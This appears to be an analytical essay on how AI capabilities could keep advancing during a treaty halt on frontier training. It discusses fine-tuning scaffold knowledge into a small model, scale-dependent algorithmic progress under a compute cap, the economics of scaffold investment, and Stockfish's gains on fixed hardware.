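Even if computation stopped growing entirely, only part of the bitter lesson would cease to apply. Methods that rely on growing computation would no longer overtake hand-built knowledge, but the gains from that knowledge could still level off. An article on the economics site Econlib argues that limits on energy and data make human cleverness more important to further progress. That may be right, but human knowledge can become the main source of progress simply because the other sources have run out.

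### Moving a scaffold into the weights

A halt that still allowed fine-tuning could make scaffolds redundant without any new frontier model. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye and colleagues also moved much of the benefit of their specialised scaffolds into the weights of Qwen3.5-9B, the small model whose failures had shaped those scaffolds. They did this in three steps:

1. The small model attempted practice tasks in a bare scaffold, while the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol used the notes to review and correct its steps.
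2. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 1,269 of these corrected runs.
3. They took away the reviewer and the notes, and tested the model in the bare scaffold.

| Setup | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, bare scaffold | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Original model, specialised scaffold | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Three fine-tuned models, bare scaffold | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |
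| One fine-tuned model for all three, bare scaffold | 47.0% | 39.3% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

The fine-tuned specialists scored 2.6 points higher on average than the original model in its specialised scaffolds. That lead could be due to chance, since each result comes from a single run on 168 tasks or fewer. But the specialists at least matched the scaffolded model overall, and they used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens per task because they no longer needed the long instructions.

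The transfer worked best for procedures, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. In chemistry, the specialised scaffold also supplied facts about reactions and a program that checked molecules, and fine-tuning replaced less of that. A single model trained on all three kinds of work kept only part of the gain on AppWorld and chemistry.

The work that went into the scaffold was not wasted, because the training depended on the scaffold's contents even though the finished model ran without it. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the model on GPT-5.6 Sol's own attempts at the chemistry tasks, its score stayed at 12%. When the reviewer could see the right answers but not the notes, the score reached only 15%.

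The draft treaty would allow fine-tuning on this scale. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If each of the 1,269 runs contained 100,000 tokens, two passes through them would take about

6 × (9 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^8) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP,

or less than a five-hundredth of the amount that needs approval. Even a model with 100 times as many weights would stay below that level.

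A frontier model would have no stronger model to review its steps. It might be able to produce its own training data, since GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it reviewed its own work with the notes, but Ye and colleagues fine-tuned only the small model. They hope each improved model will help build the next scaffold. If that works, workflow rules will keep moving into the weights during a halt, much as they do now with each new release.

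### Smaller models under a training cap

New models could also improve while staying under the cap. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match a pre-halt frontier model trained with 10^26 FLOP after a little over four years, and later models under the same limit would overtake it. Scaffolds built for the old model would still be at risk from better models, only later than today. This is one reason the treaty restricts research as well as training.

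An estimate of threefold gains each year may be too high for training runs of a fixed size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. They estimate that algorithms became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 for training runs at the 2023 frontier, but perhaps only 20 times as efficient for runs of 10^16 FLOP.

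Two changes account for 88% of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other measured improvements together contribute a factor of only about 2.6 over the whole period. Part of the apparently steady invention may therefore have come from using the same few inventions in ever larger training runs, which a cap would prevent.

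Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this could mean for the treaty, using somewhat different figures for the same changes. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months with training runs growing as they did historically. With runs held at 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, so a hundredfold gain would take about seven years instead of four. Most of that slower progress came from the transformer alone, so the same gain would take much longer without another invention of that size. Forethought concludes that a cap on training would work better than people had thought, and that a ban on research would be less necessary.

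The evidence for this is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with no more than 29 million weights and extrapolated to far larger runs. Their estimates stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted trends to published results instead of running experiments, had found little sign that algorithms changed how fast models improve with scale.

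Researchers might also respond to a cap by looking for different algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme form of scale dependence with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation for training. If A and T are both 100, then C is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, but doubling both raises C to 40,000. Under this formula, a cap on T would soon make better algorithms useless. But the paper points out that researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs precisely because runs were growing. If runs stopped growing, more of them would probably look for methods that work well at a fixed size.

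Small models might also catch up with the old frontier without going far beyond it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that techniques such as distillation, in which one model learns from another, may lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than they produce new ones. A small model nearly as good as the fixed one would not take over its hardest tasks, but it could replace the fixed model and its scaffold on routine work, where price matters more.

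### When a scaffold has time to pay for itself

A halt would also change which scaffolds are worth building. Suppose a scaffold costs $1 million and saves a company $100,000 a month. If a new model replaces it after six months, the company loses $400,000. If it lasts five years, the company gains $5 million before upkeep. Brown's advice not to spend six months building something that may last only six more makes sense in the first case but not in the second.

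When scaffolding stays useful for longer, smaller improvements also become worthwhile. A second project that costs $1 million and saves $25,000 a month takes 40 months to break even. Few companies would start it while new models arrive several times a year, but many might during a ten-year halt. If saturation means the point where further work is no longer worth its cost, a halt would delay saturation without making any single improvement more effective.

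This depends on whether companies expect the halt to last. If there is a 5% chance each month that the halt ends and a new model replaces the scaffold, the scaffold lasts 20 months on average and returns about $2 million. At 10%, it only breaks even on average. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, but they list several ways it might fail. A company that shared those doubts might go on building for the next six months.

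Cheaper inference would reduce some of the savings. If the scaffold saves money by using fewer tokens, and token prices halve every year, it returns about $2.3 million over five years instead of $6 million. A scaffold that prevents expensive mistakes would keep more of its value.

A company that planned to keep one model for years would have more reason to study that model's weaknesses. But the many releases of Qwen Code suggest that more investment doesn't guarantee better results.

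### Chess programs on fixed hardware

Computer chess has a long record of gains from better software on the same hardware. A chess program searches through possible moves and uses an evaluation function to judge the resulting positions. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64% against them, with a draw counting as half a win.

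Gains from better software are hard to separate from gains from faster computers because programmers design new programs for new machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed running old and new programs on both old and new hardware. Later experiments compared Fritz, the 1995 computer chess champion, to Stockfish 8, a 2016 program with a handwritten evaluation function. Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the computation that Fritz used.

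That is an average efficiency gain of about 20% a year for two decades, without neural networks. It is the best sign in chess that hand-built software can keep improving for a long time on the same hardware. But cheaper hardware alone would have cut the cost of winning that championship by far more than a thousandfold over a similar period.

Stockfish, an open-source project, has kept improving since then. In 2021, its developers reported that version 14 was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, a top program in 2016. The project tests versions by playing them against each other, which a commenter on Christiano's post warned overstates their gains. By that measure, version 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

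A large part of the progress came from replacing the hand-written evaluation function, which experts had built from chess concepts and tuned over many test games. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, in August 2020 the project added a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. With the same time limits and ordinary processors, the version with the network won 24,193 games against the old one, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a lead of about 93 Elo points.

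The network then kept improving. By August 2023, when the developers deleted the hand-written function, that function was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to project documentation quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*. Version 16.1 was the first release without it.

So a learned part can overtake a hand-built one even when the hardware stays the same. Similarly, if frontier models stopped improving, a small judge model, like the one trained on scientists' ratings, could replace a scaffold's hand-written rules for choosing among a frontier model's answers.

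But these tests held only the playing hardware constant. For version 14, the team behind Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a larger neural network, supplied billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and Stockfish evaluated billions more. Version 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions. Training therefore included computation that would have taken Stockfish too long during a game, which fits Sutton's explanation. Christiano wanted his comparison to exclude such knowledge if the old program's makers could not have afforded the computation needed to produce it.

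A halt might not prevent that sort of training. By 2021 the project could train a good network in a couple of hours on graphics chips. Two hours on one high-end AI chip uses less than 10^19 FLOP, far below the level at which the draft treaty requires approval, though evaluating the positions takes extra computation.

Human knowledge of chess also remained useful. Version 18 gave the network new inputs that describe threats, and version 19 added others for pairs of pawns. These inputs determine which features the network considers, and training determines how much weight each one gets. Storing answers helped less. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that a 140-terabyte database of solved endgames adds about 50 points.

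Chess also differs from a halt in frontier training because Stockfish's developers could replace the part of the program that judges positions, while developers building a scaffold around a fixed model can't replace the model, which supplies most of the judgment. A closer comparison would keep Stockfish's 2019 evaluation function and let programmers change only the search and the stored knowledge around it.

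Feedback is also much better in chess. Every game ends with a clear result, and Stockfish's developers played 60,000 of them to measure the network's lead to within about 2 points. Few companies could test a scaffold change on 60,000 tasks with reliable scores, so they would often have to decide whether to keep a small improvement without knowing if it was real.
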